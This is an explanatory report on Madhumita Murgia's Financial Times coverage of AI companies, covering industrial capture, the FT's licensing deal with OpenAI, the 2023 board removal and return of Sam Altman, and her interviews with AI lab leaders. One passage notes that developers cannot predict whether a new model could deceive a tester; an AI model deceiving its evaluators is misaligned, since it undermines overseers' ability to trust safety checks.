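# Madhumita Murgia's Financial Times reporting on AI companies, the 2023 OpenAI board crisis and who oversees AI safety

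## Murgia's work on AI companies at the Financial Times

Madhumita Murgia covers artificial intelligence for the Financial Times (FT), the London business newspaper. She became its first AI editor in February 2023, about ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its tech and AI news editor in November 2026. Much of her work concerns OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the frontier labs that build the most capable AI models. Their leaders have publicly warned that AI could do catastrophic harm, but they are racing each other to build it. Murgia's sources disagree about whether these companies can be trusted to put safety first, and about who should oversee them.

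### Career

Murgia studied biology at Oxford and worked there on AIDS vaccine research before taking a master's degree in science journalism at New York University. She was a senior editor at Wired and tech editor at the Daily Telegraph, according to the trade magazine InPublishing. She joined the FT in 2016 and became its European technology correspondent. She co-hosts Tech Tonic, the paper's technology podcast, which has run a series on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans.

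Tobitt (2023) reported in *FT creates AI editor role to lead coverage on new tech* that the AI editor's job covered the business, companies, policy and science of AI. Murgia was to be the paper's lead correspondent on the subject and to help colleagues on other desks with it. In an interview excerpted by Roush (2023) in *How the FT is leading the way by hiring an AI editor*, she described the work as breaking news and explaining how the technologies function, with a particular interest in their effect on daily life, "for better and worse". Her book *Code Dependent* (2024), about AI's impact on ordinary people in nine countries, was shortlisted for the first Women's Prize for Non-Fiction, according to SXSW London's festival profile, *Madhumita Murgia*. In her newest post, she oversees the FT's tech and AI news coverage worldwide, according to Roush (2026) in *FT promotes Murgia to tech and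 AI news editor*.

### The three companies in 2023

All three build large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, which learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce language. OpenAI and DeepMind also had a bigger stated goal, artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions vary, but AGI usually means AI about as capable as humans across most intellectual work.

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Existential risks include both extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Several people who have funded or helped govern these companies have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Part of that movement prioritizes risks from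 AI.

These worries shaped how the companies were structured. OpenAI began as a charity in December 2015. Large models soon cost more than donations could cover, so in 2019 it created a commercial subsidiary that could take investors' money and pay them a capped return. The charity's board kept control of the subsidiary and could dismiss the chief executive. Its duty was to the charity's mission of AGI that benefits humanity.

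Microsoft invested $1bn in OpenAI in 2019 and agreed in January 2023 to invest more, reportedly $10bn. It had no seat on the board, but OpenAI trained and ran its models on Microsoft's computers. The directors had the legal authority, but OpenAI could not do without Microsoft's money and machines. The board removed Altman in November 2023, and he was back within five days.

Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. In September 2023 it published details of a further safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trustees could elect one of the five directors at first and a majority later. Shareholders therefore still chose most of the board in 2023, and a large enough majority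 of them could change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent. Anthropic also needed outside money, and Amazon agreed in September to invest up to $4bn.

Google bought DeepMind, a London company, in 2014. The founders then spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would give them more autonomy, but Google ended the talks in 2021 without agreeing to one. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined Google DeepMind, which competed with ChatGPT as a division of a listed company.

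The companies also largely controlled testing before release. They used red teams, people asked to find a model's faults by trying to make it misbehave. Each company chose the testers and decided what to do about their findings.

### Industrial capture and the Transformer authors

In March 2023 Murgia wrote about industrial capture, the dominance of AI research by the few private companies with the money, computers and data to build these models. She credited earlier work by Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who is president of the messaging service Signal. In *The Steep Cost of Capture*, Whittaker (2021) had argued that the celebrated AI advances of the previous decade came mainly from data and computing power controlled by a few large firms, rather than from fundamental scientific breakthroughs.

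Murgia writes in her article that companies' share of the biggest AI models rose from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021. The figures come from a paper by researchers at MIT and Virginia Tech, published in Science the same month. They calculated industry's share of the ten biggest models and smoothed the series with a three-year rolling average. "Biggest" means having the most parameters, the values adjusted during training. The researchers chose size because it roughly tracks both computing power and capability.

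The 96 per cent figure covers a small group of very large systems, not AI research as a whole. Companies contributed to 38 per cent of papers at the leading AI conferences in 2020, up from 22 per cent in 2000, and universities still produce the largest volume of papers. The count would be hard to repeat today because companies no longer publish the sizes of many models. OpenAI, for example, kept GPT-4's size secret when it released the model in the month of Murgia's article.

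Other measures in the Science paper point the same way, though less steeply:

- About 21 per cent of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2004, and almost 70 per cent in 2020.
- Industry, alone or with universities, had the leading result on a set of 20 standard tests 62 per cent of the time before 2017, and 91 per cent of the time from 2020.
- Industry's models were on average 29 times bigger than academic ones in 2021. That comparison covers image recognition only.
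- US government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5bn to AI in 2021. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had spent as much on DeepMind alone in 2019.

The researchers acknowledged that industry's spending also produces free tools that academics use, and they did not ask for universities to regain any particular share of the field. They feared that even if a government required audits of company models, outside academics would struggle to interpret those models if they had neither access to them nor the resources to build comparable ones.

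Murgia's July 2023 article follows eight people who helped create this industry. As Google researchers in 2017, they wrote the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and almost every other large language model. Recurrent neural networks, the standard systems then, read a sentence one word at a time, which was slow and made it hard to connect words that were far apart. A Transformer processes all the words at once and calculates how relevant each one is to the others. That suits chips that do many calculations in parallel, so engineers could train much larger models on much more text.

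Google published the idea, but others used it to make the famous product. By the summer of 2023 all eight authors had left or were leaving. In Murgia's account, the reason seems to be that Google was badly placed to take risks and launch new kinds of product quickly. A Bloomberg Opinion column from the same month, Advisor Perspectives' *AI Superstars That Google Lost* (2023), also blamed the company's size. It estimated Google's AI staff at 7,133 from LinkedIn profiles, compared with about 150 AI researchers at OpenAI. Size cannot be the whole explanation, since the same large company had hired the eight and let them write the paper.

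Most of them went on to found AI companies, as the chipmaker NVIDIA noted when it brought seven of them together on stage in 2024. Aidan Gomez co-founded Cohere and Noam Shazeer co-founded Character.AI, while Łukasz Kaiser joined OpenAI. This complicates the idea of capture a little, because Google could not hold on to its invention or its inventors, which shows that industry can dominate AI without any one firm doing so. But their start-ups were also private companies that needed the same scarce chips and very large investments as everyone else, and Shazeer returned to Google in 2024.

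### Whose article is it?

Teams write much of the FT's AI coverage, and readers can easily credit Murgia with her colleagues' work. For example, Richard Waters and John Thornhill wrote the Financial Times' *OpenAI and the rift at the heart of Silicon Valley* (2023), although its subject falls within her beat. Syndication makes such mistakes easier. The audio service Curio presents its recording of the piece, dated 16 December 2023, under the newspaper's logo. The FT has also hired specialists. Melissa Heikkilä joined from MIT Technology Review as AI correspondent in January 2025, as Talking Biz News' *Financial Times hires Heikkilä as AI correspondent* announced.

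It is sensible to credit Murgia where she has a byline, name her colleagues where they have one, and otherwise write "the FT". A shared byline doesn't show who found out what. Opinions expressed in Murgia's interviews belong to the interviewees. Since November 2026, bylines have been a poorer guide to her influence because she now oversees stories published under other people's names.

### The FT's deal with OpenAI

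On 29 April 2024 the FT announced a licensing agreement with OpenAI, a company that Murgia covers, and the paper's story about it carried her byline. The agreement allowed ChatGPT to answer questions with short summaries and quotations from FT articles, with links to them. It also allowed OpenAI to train its models on the FT's archive, including paywalled articles, according to Nieman Lab's *The Financial Times inks new licensing deal with OpenAI* (2024). The agreement did not cover the other titles of Nikkei, the FT's Japanese owner.

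The companies did not disclose the price, according to a Bloomberg report on TechCentral. OpenAI's deal with News Corp the following month was reportedly worth $250m over five years, but News Corp is a much bigger publisher, so that figure is a poor guide to the value of the FT's deal. The FT had also bought access to ChatGPT's business version from OpenAI for all its employees earlier that year.

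Journalists have long worried that a newspaper may go easy on a company that pays it. In *Licensing deals, litigation raise raft of familiar questions* (2024), the Columbia Journalism Review asked when and how the FT would disclose its deal with OpenAI in stories about the company, and whether the deal would affect those stories. The Associated Press, which signed with OpenAI in 2023, ends its reports on the company with a sentence disclosing the agreement. Axios does something similar in the body of *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026), which lists the outlet's own funding from OpenAI alongside the company's other news deals.

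John Ridding, then chief executive of the FT Group, defended the agreement on other grounds, arguing that AI companies ought to pay publishers, that users benefit when chatbots draw on reliable sources, and that the FT would learn early how people find news through AI. The safeguards he mentioned were for "the FT's content and brand". The announcement, which OpenAI reposted as *We're bringing the Financial Times' world-class journalism to ChatGPT* (2024), contains no commitment about how the paper would report on OpenAI.

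The FT has detailed rules on telling readers when it uses AI. Lohn and Simon (2025), in *Tricky Trade-Offs on a Transparency Spectrum*, interviewed 12 FT managers and specialists about these rules and found nine factors that determine what readers see. None of the nine concerns reporting on a company that the FT does business with, though that was outside the study's scope. Liz Lohn was the FT's product director for AI, and the FT had the right to review the final draft for sensitive information.

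Lohn and Simon also show that OpenAI is not the only AI company with commercial ties to the FT. Ask FT, a chatbot that answers subscribers' questions from the archive, runs on Anthropic's technology. A notice tells users this, which Lohn and Simon cite as an example of a disclosure required by an AI provider's contract. CJR pointed out that Google has worked with the FT and its consulting arm for years. The FT has therefore had commercial ties to all three companies at the centre of Murgia's beat, if Google is counted as DeepMind's owner.

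Neither Romero (2025) nor IPPR (2026) shows that any of this has changed the coverage. Romero's *The OpenAI-American Media Merger Is Now Complete* listed the FT among many outlets with OpenAI deals and asked whether they could still be unbiased, but a list of deals does not measure bias. *Revealed*, from the British think tank IPPR, analysed which news outlets AI tools draw on, not how those outlets write about AI companies.

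The best reason for concern comes from the car industry. Beattie and colleagues found that US newspapers between 2000 and 2014 reported significantly less on major safety recalls by car brands that advertised with them often, according to *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026). Commercial pressure can therefore keep stories from appearing, and readers have no way to notice the omission. However, an advertiser can withdraw its business at short notice, while a licensing contract normally runs for a fixed term, so the pressure may be weaker until renewal approaches.

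The FT has kept publishing stories that OpenAI cannot have welcomed. In April 2025 Cristina Criddle reported that the company had sharply cut the time it gave testers to check new models for safety. Her report is evidence against a simple claim that the deal bought the paper's silence, but a few critical articles cannot show that nothing was softened or dropped. No study appears to have compared the FT's coverage of OpenAI before and after April 2024. A fair test would need a similar newspaper with no stake in the company, which rules out the New York Times, an obvious candidate, because it has been suing OpenAI since December 2023.

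## Why OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman, and why he returned

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members. Altman, the chair Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at the company. The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Three directors had left earlier that year, so four votes were enough for a majority, and the bylaws let a majority remove a colleague without warning. Sutskever and the three outside directors removed Altman on Friday 17 November.

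The FT covered the crisis as a team. Murgia shares the byline on "OpenAI directors in talks with Sam Altman on rejoining board" with Richard Waters and George Hammond, according to a Google News listing. Reprints of the FT's other news reports from that week omit the main bylines.

### From dismissal to return

Late on Thursday 16 November, Sutskever told Altman that the board wanted to talk to him at noon the next day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer and the board's choice for interim chief executive, was the only executive who knew what was coming. The four directors dismissed Altman on a Google Meet video call and announced it minutes later, according to the FT's account of the weekend, reprinted in The Irish Times as *‘I’ve never seen anything like this’*.

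In a statement quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Board Fires CEO Sam Altman*, the board said it removed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and this had hindered the directors in doing their job. The board gave no examples. It also removed Brockman as chair, and he quit within hours, as did three senior researchers.

On Saturday Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a memo first reported by Axios that the decision had nothing to do with "malfeasance" or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. He called it a "breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". Investors were already working to reverse the dismissal. The FT reported in *OpenAI staff and investors swing behind Altman returning as CEO* that Microsoft and the venture capital firms Thrive and Sequoia were in touch with one another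 and with Altman, and that one leading investor expected the board to be gone by the end of the weekend.

Altman returned to the office on Sunday to negotiate and demanded that the directors resign. They refused, and that night they replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, who had publicly called for AI companies to slow down. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. The company also offered to hire any OpenAI employees who wanted to follow them.

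By Monday morning, more than 500 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to accept that offer unless the whole board resigned. By the end of the day, 747 had signed, according to *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), an FT report reprinted in The Irish Times. Sutskever also signed, and wrote on X that he deeply regretted taking part in the board's actions. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo still refused to resign.

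The board gave way late on Tuesday 21 November, when it was already Wednesday in London, and agreed that Altman would return as chief executive. The new board had three members: Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, who became chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and Altman and Brockman did not get their seats back. Altman also agreed to an investigation into the events.

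### Lost trust

The Financial Times' *Majority of OpenAI staff threaten to quit unless Sam Altman is reinstated* (2023) quotes a person with direct knowledge of the board's thinking, who said, "There was no one big problem." According to this person, the directors had "reached the point where they couldn't believe what Sam told them", and it had become "impossible to oversee" him.

This explanation doesn't require a scandal, because outside directors are part-time and learn most of what they know about a company from its chief executive. If they can't rely on what he says, they can't supervise him, even if each falsehood is minor. The explanation also fits the board's statement, in which the board complained about candour without mentioning any event.

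Much of the later evidence supports it. Toner said on a TED podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund. She also said that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, and that two executives had told the board of "psychological abuse" by Altman and supplied screenshots. Altman responded that he strongly disagreed with her recollection of events.

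Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal added specific incidents in *The Optimist*, her 2025 biography of Altman. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an extract from the book, Altman told the directors in winter 2022 that a safety board run jointly with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the safety board had approved only one. Directors also learned from an employee, not from Altman, that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. The technology newsletter Platformer called Hagey's book "the most thorough explanation to date".

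In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker described the memos Sutskever sent to the outside directors before the dismissal. He had compiled about 70 pages of messages and other documents, some photographed with a phone, apparently to avoid detection on company devices. One memo began with a list of Altman's alleged patterns of behaviour, and the first item was "Lying". The magazine also drew on notes by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the article's description of the material as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". International Business Times UK also stressed that the complaints described a pattern rather than a single quarrel.

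In Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Shivon Zilis testified that directors had felt "extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT without proper communication with them, Techeconomy reported. Zilis had left the board in 2023, before the dismissal. Her testimony supports part of Toner's account, but she works for Musk's company Neuralink, so she was hardly a neutral witness. A jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026. The case was about OpenAI's change from a charity into a business, so the jury didn't rule on whether the directors were right about Altman.

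These accounts are less independent of one another than they look. Sutskever testified that most of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati. Toner was one of its recipients, and Hagey relied on insiders. Much of the case against Altman therefore comes from a few people who had worked closely with him, several of whom had fallen out with him. The documents make it hard to believe that the directors invented their reason afterwards, but they don't prove that every accusation was fair.

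The evidence most favourable to Altman is a review that the law firm WilmerHale finished in March 2024. OpenAI published a summary. The lawyers agreed that the board had lost trust in Altman and had acted within its "broad discretion", but found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". They also criticized the directors for acting hastily, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman answer their concerns.

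"Did not mandate removal" only weakly exonerates Altman, because a board may dismiss a chief executive it doesn't trust even if nothing he has done requires it. The review itself also calls for caution. Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, chose the firm (OpenAI, 2023). OpenAI never published a full report, and according to The New Yorker the lawyers did not write one, so outsiders can't check how the review dealt with Sutskever's memos.

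### Safety and speed

Many people assumed at the time that the cautious side of OpenAI had tried to stop the commercial side. "They had an argument about moving too fast. That's it," one investor told the FT. Other sources described a widening split between those who wanted to release products quickly and those who put safety first, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman ousted over ‘breakdown in communication’, memo says*.

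The directors' backgrounds made this plausible. Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism. Since July, Sutskever had co-led a team working on how to control superintelligent AI, which he thought could lead to human extinction. In October, Toner had co-written a paper that implicitly criticized OpenAI for releasing ChatGPT without detailed safety testing and for encouraging Google and others to rush their own reviews. Altman, meanwhile, was launching products quickly and had held OpenAI's first developer conference less than two weeks before his dismissal.

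But the people who spoke for OpenAI that week denied that safety was the reason. Lightcap did so in a memo, and so did Shear, who might have been expected to sympathize with a safety-minded board. Shear wrote that the directors "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety", and that he would not have taken the job without their support for selling OpenAI's models. WilmerHale later concluded that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the decision. The FT's investor was also not on the board, and investors had complained all weekend that nobody would tell them why Altman was removed.

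Reuters reported on 22 November 2023 that OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery, known as Q*, shortly before Altman's dismissal. In 2024, Helen Toner, who was on the board that dismissed him, didn't give the letter as a reason.

I think the board dismissed Altman because it no longer trusted him, and safety was one of the main subjects on which he had lost its trust. Several of the alleged falsehoods concerned safety, including the GPT-4 approvals and the processes that Toner mentioned. The memos also accused Altman of deceiving the board about safety protocols. WilmerHale's finding and Toner's account can both be true if the directors had no objection to a particular product but no longer believed what Altman told them about how OpenAI checked its products. That was a serious problem for a board whose legal duty was to make AGI benefit humanity.

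### Altman's outside ventures

Altman was also trying to start a company to make AI chips. One person told the FT that board members were worried about his efforts to raise "as much as $100bn" from Middle Eastern investors and Masayoshi Son, the founder of SoftBank, to compete with Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC. The FT's account of the weekend gives the sum as "tens of billions". Neither figure is firm, because the company did not yet exist.

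The conflict of interest is clear, because OpenAI needed huge numbers of chips and its chief executive might have ended up on both sides of the deal to buy them. He would also have been raising money on the strength of his position at OpenAI. Altman had other projects, including a cryptocurrency, a nuclear energy venture and plans for a consumer device. Directors of a charity would have had good reason to ask whose interests he was serving.

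However, there is little evidence that the chip plan was the deciding factor. Toner's main example of an undisclosed interest was the start-up fund, which Altman legally owned while presenting himself as a director with no financial stake in OpenAI. OpenAI replied that the ownership was temporary and that he had no financial interest in the fund. OpenAI's summary of WilmerHale's findings doesn't mention the chip company. Altman's ventures probably mattered most as further examples of things the board felt it should have known.

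### Personalities and communication

Altman's supporters thought the directors had mishandled a disagreement that competent people could have settled. The FT's account of the weekend gives this view considerable space. It contrasts Altman, "restless and irrepressibly ambitious", with the more deliberate Sutskever, and traces the break partly to their different personalities. Bloomberg reported that Altman had reduced Sutskever's role in October, which would have given Sutskever a personal grievance. Sutskever changed his mind within three days, which makes the removal look even less like a decision of principle.

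Lightcap's memo supports this reading, and he wrote it after several conversations with the board. WilmerHale's criticism of the process supports it too. Even Taylor, describing the findings in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, spoke of a "significant breakdown in trust between the prior board, and Sam and Greg", which blames neither side.

This explanation doesn't rule out dishonesty, since communication can break down because one person is not telling the truth. If Altman misled the directors, "a breakdown in communication" is a polite name for what they accused him of. Sutskever's regret is also weaker evidence than it first appeared. The FT reported that staff had put him under increasing pressure over the weekend, and the company he had helped to build was collapsing. A director who received his memos told The New Yorker that Sutskever had been "terrified" when he sent them.

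Murati supplied much of the evidence against Altman, but she testified in 2026 that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the board for clearer reasons. She said OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Her position shows that someone could share many of the complaints about Altman and still oppose his dismissal, and the complaints may have been sound even if the board's decision was poor.

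### What the FT's first reports got right

The FT had the central explanation within three days. Its source said there was "no one big problem", which has held up better than almost anything else published that week. The paper also saw Lightcap's memo on the day he sent it, and reported that the exact reason for the dismissal remained unclear.

The reports from that week contain far less about what happened before the video call. They don't mention Sutskever's memos, which stayed largely secret for years. They describe Murati as a close lieutenant of Altman who knew of the plan because she was to take over, and don't suggest that she had supplied evidence against him. Waters and Thornhill's long read in the Financial Times, published after Altman's return, discusses Toner's paper but not her later claim that Altman had reacted to it by lying to other directors to try to push her off the board.

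This is partly because investors and Altman's allies were talking to reporters constantly, while the directors said almost nothing in public. The Saturday report therefore said that an investor was confident the board would be gone by the end of the weekend, and that another person predicted "the whole board will resign". The change of board came two days later than the investor expected, and the other prediction was wrong because D'Angelo stayed. After Altman's return, the FT's Lex Newsletter called it "incredible" that the public still did not know why he had been dismissed.

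### Why the board lost

The directors had the authority to dismiss Altman but no way to make employees stay. OpenAI's value lay largely in a few hundred people who knew how to build and run its models, and rivals were eager to hire them. Nadella's offer then made a mass resignation practical, because employees would have jobs, familiar colleagues and Microsoft's computers to work on.

The typical employee also had good financial reasons to want Altman back. Thrive was about to lead a purchase of up to $1bn of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86bn, and the crisis had put the sale in doubt. Many staff also admired Altman and were angry at how the directors had treated him, so money alone does not explain the letter.

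Microsoft had no vote on the board, but its funding gave it considerable influence. It had committed up to $13bn, part of it as computing credits, and had not yet handed over all of the money. Fortune (2023) described a reported plan to threaten lawsuits and withhold computing from OpenAI. The directors had to take that possibility seriously, whether or not anyone would have carried it out. Some customers were already approaching Anthropic and Cohere in case OpenAI failed.

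The directors' silence made the crisis worse. People trying to reverse the dismissal were surprised that the board made no effort to win support inside or outside the company. Staff had to choose between a leader they knew and four directors who would not explain themselves. According to the staff's letter, the board had told executives that destroying OpenAI could be "consistent with the mission". That was a defensible reading of a charity's duty to humanity, but it was unlikely to persuade people whose jobs depended on the company.

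Toner said that the directors had feared Altman would undermine them if he learned of the plan, which explains why they consulted so few people beforehand. Hagey's account helps explain their silence afterwards. She reports that they felt unable to reveal that much of their evidence had come from Murati, who was by then the interim chief executive and working to bring Altman back. The directors had prepared a case for removing Altman but had not prepared to defend the decision. WilmerHale found that they had not expected it to "destabilize" the company, Fortune (2024) reported.

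Platformer asked whether it would have mattered if the public had known the reasons at the time. Publishing the memos might have won over some employees and made it harder for Microsoft to back Altman so quickly. It would not have changed who owned the computers or removed the financial incentive to bring him back. I suspect that with a fuller explanation, the directors would still have lost but negotiated a better settlement.

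The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord told Waters and Thornhill that "on paper, the board had the power", but that much of it seemed in practice to lie with Altman, the employees and Microsoft. The directors still won two concessions, the investigation and Altman's exclusion from the board. The investigation ended in March 2024, and OpenAI gave Altman back his seat.

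## What the heads of AI companies told Murgia

Murgia interviewed Mira Murati and Sam Altman of OpenAI in 2023, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in 2024. In her interviews and elsewhere, they have given three main reasons for building a technology they consider dangerous. They expect AI to bring enormous benefits, especially in medicine. They think developers can learn to make powerful AI safe only by working with it. And they want careful developers, preferably in democracies, to build it first.

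### Mira Murati, June 2023

Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer when Murgia profiled her. OpenAI had planned ChatGPT as a research demonstration, according to a repost of the profile, Today in the Markets' *OpenAI’s Mira Murati*. It reached 1mn users in five days, at least ten times more than Murati had expected. She said this "contact with reality" was incredibly important because it showed the company what to work on next. Users' feedback also helped make the models "more aligned, more helpful".

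The safety argument for this is that developers can't foresee everything people will do with a model, so they should release it early and fix what goes wrong while models are still weak enough for mistakes to be tolerable. Altman made a similar case that year in an interview for The Atlantic's *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?*, saying that early releases give the public time to prepare. But he also said that OpenAI had built a dangerous AI it would never release. A company that learns by releasing models still has to recognize beforehand which ones are too dangerous to release.

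Early release also speeds up competitors. Murgia writes that ChatGPT led companies such as Google to "rush out rival chatbots", so a launch meant to give society time to adjust may have reduced that time. Releasing early works best when the harms are easy to notice and reverse.

Murati said of the risks that she supported technical "guardrails", and that people used the systems "more like assistive tools" and did not rely on them blindly. That was a reasonable answer for the chatbots of 2023, but OpenAI was trying to build something much more capable. She described its mission as "to get to artificial general intelligence and figure out how to deploy that safely".

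The published article doesn't cover who should decide whether the guardrails are good enough. Murati led OpenAI's research, product and safety teams, the Associated Press reported (O'Brien, 2023). She was therefore responsible for both safety and launching products. OpenAI reportedly made $28mn in 2022 and projected $200mn for 2023.

In a July 2023 Wired interview, which The Jerusalem Post summarized, Murati said she had joined OpenAI in 2018 because she thought it was the only organization at the time with an incentive both to advance AI and to make sure it went well. OpenAI was still a charity without a commercial arm that year, so its incentives had changed by the time Murgia met her.

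Murati left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Thinking Machines Lab. According to *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026), she was arguing by June 2026 that AI has too few structural checks, a concern that goes well beyond technical guardrails. By then she had seen OpenAI's board try and fail to remove its chief executive. However, she holds a deciding vote on her own company's board, so it provides little structural check on her.

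### Sam Altman, November 2023

Murgia's interview with Altman, *OpenAI chief seeks new Microsoft funds to build 'superintelligence'*, appeared in the Financial Times on 13 November 2023, four days before the board dismissed him. It is mostly about money and computing power. Altman hoped that Microsoft would keep investing and expected "to raise a lot more over time", because "training expenses are just huge". He said OpenAI's real product was "magic intelligence in the sky", not ChatGPT or the new GPT Store.

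Altman said he split his time between researching how to build superintelligence and finding the computing power for it. He summed up the vision as "to make AGI, figure out how to make it safe" and then "figure out the benefits". Critics could object that he put safety second, but this was a spoken remark and he may not have meant the order as a timetable.

He also said that predicting a model's capabilities was important for safety, but that GPT-5's abilities were "a fun guessing game for us" until OpenAI trained it. Developers can predict some things. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 describes how the company used much smaller training runs, some with less than a ten-thousandth of the computing power, to forecast the model's overall error in predicting text. But developers can't tell from a lower average error whether a model will be able to find security flaws, for example, or deceive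 a tester, so they have to train the model and then check.

That makes the period between training and release very important. OpenAI later cut that period sharply, according to Cristina Criddle's 2025 report in the FT. If nobody can predict what a new model will do, there is more reason to study powerful models directly, but also more reason to take time over it.

Altman's need for money raises a different problem. Dorothy Lund, a law professor at Columbia, told the FT that a company with a mission is "in a dangerous position" if it depends on investors' money (reprinted in The Irish Times, 2025). She said such a company has to please its investors so that they keep writing enormous cheques.

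OpenAI's 2025 funding round supports her point. Fortune (2025) reported that SoftBank committed $30bn but could reduce its investment to $20bn if OpenAI did not restructure in time. The existing structure was meant to protect the charity's mission, so a large investor was in effect offering $10bn to change it. OpenAI responded by turning the business into a public benefit corporation and leaving the charity in control. In 2023 Altman had told Murgia only that the Microsoft partnership would let both companies make money, "and everybody is happy".

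The published interview contains nothing about the board or outside oversight. Murgia may have asked about either, since newspapers print only part of a conversation. In hindsight, this is the biggest gap in the article, because OpenAI's board fired Altman soon afterwards.

In a May 2025 interview, reprinted as The Irish Times' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2025), the FT asked Altman why society should let a handful of men decide the future. He said that AI's developers were "committed to meeting the gravity of the moment with responsible technology". The interviewer called this "a response unlikely to convince".

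Altman argued more convincingly that the public should influence AI "very heavily", and that users could help OpenAI decide what the limits should be. Hundreds of millions of people have a wider range of experience than any board, but they can react only to what a company has already released, and what users want is not always good for them. Altman described people so attached to a version of ChatGPT that they begged OpenAI never to delete it. A company that simply followed its users' wishes would have made that problem worse.

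### Demis Hassabis, October 2024

Hassabis spoke to Murgia a day after learning he had won a share of the Nobel Prize in chemistry. Murgia (2024) writes in *It feels like a watershed moment for AI* that they discussed the scientific puzzles he wants to solve next, AI's role in scientific progress, the path to AGI and what will happen once it arrives.

The prize was for AlphaFold, probably the best example of a benefit an AI company has already delivered. Proteins are long chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, and the shape largely determines what a protein does. Working out a single structure in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold predicts the structure from the amino acid sequence. It has predicted more than 200 million structures, and over 3 million researchers use it, according to Fortune (2026). Hassabis also runs Isomorphic Labs, a Google spinoff that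 uses the technology to design drugs, for instance by predicting how a potential drug will attach to a protein.

But AlphaFold is a specialized system, and DeepMind solved the main problem in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. Its success is strong evidence that AI can help science, but much weaker evidence that companies need to race towards AGI. Governments could in principle encourage more systems like AlphaFold while slowing the development of general ones.

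Hassabis would reply that AlphaFold was only a start. Protein folding suited AI unusually well because scientists had already determined a great many structures to train on and could check each prediction by experiment. Much of medicine is messier, and a general system might help where nobody can build a specialized one. In a talk reported by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he describes his goal as "the ultimate tool for science". He thinks AGI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster.

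This is a good reason to want AGI eventually, but it doesn't explain why companies should hurry. During a delay, people would die of diseases that AI might have cured. Whether a delay is justified despite those deaths depends on how much it would reduce the danger.

Hassabis defends the race without much enthusiasm. In the Stanford account he calls the competition "the most ferocious" in history, worries about a "race to the bottom" among the leading labs and asks for "smart regulation" that can keep up. DeepMind is also one of the competitors. Murgia notes in her introduction that it merged with Google Brain in response to rivals, but that the combined company has kept working on fundamental science.

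### Dario Amodei, December 2024

In their interview, Murgia and Amodei discussed his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, concentration in the AI industry and why democracies should lead in AI. The essay, published two months earlier, is about 15,000 words long and describes the benefits of AI in more detail than any of the other leaders had.

He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work independently for days or weeks. A company could run millions of copies at once, which he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He predicts that these systems could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten.

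That is a huge claim, but Amodei qualifies it by treating intelligence as one of several things that progress requires. Experiments on cells and animals take time, data may not exist, and clinical trials and regulators are slow. Once these become the bottlenecks, adding intelligence helps less and less. He therefore expects science to go roughly ten times faster, rather than advance almost instantly.

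Amodei says the same benefits are why he talks about danger. He told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that he felt "obligated to warn about the risks" because the future could be so good if people handled AI well, according to a transcript published by The Singju Post. In January 2026 he published a darker sequel, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which he wrote that humanity "is about to be handed almost unimaginable power" and doubted that its institutions were mature enough to use it well.

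#### Should democracies lead?

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei argues that a coalition of democracies should secure the supply of chips, develop AI quickly and restrict rivals' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would gain a military advantage, then offer other countries a share of AI's benefits in return for their support. After the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Anthropic again called for democracies to keep the lead in AI.

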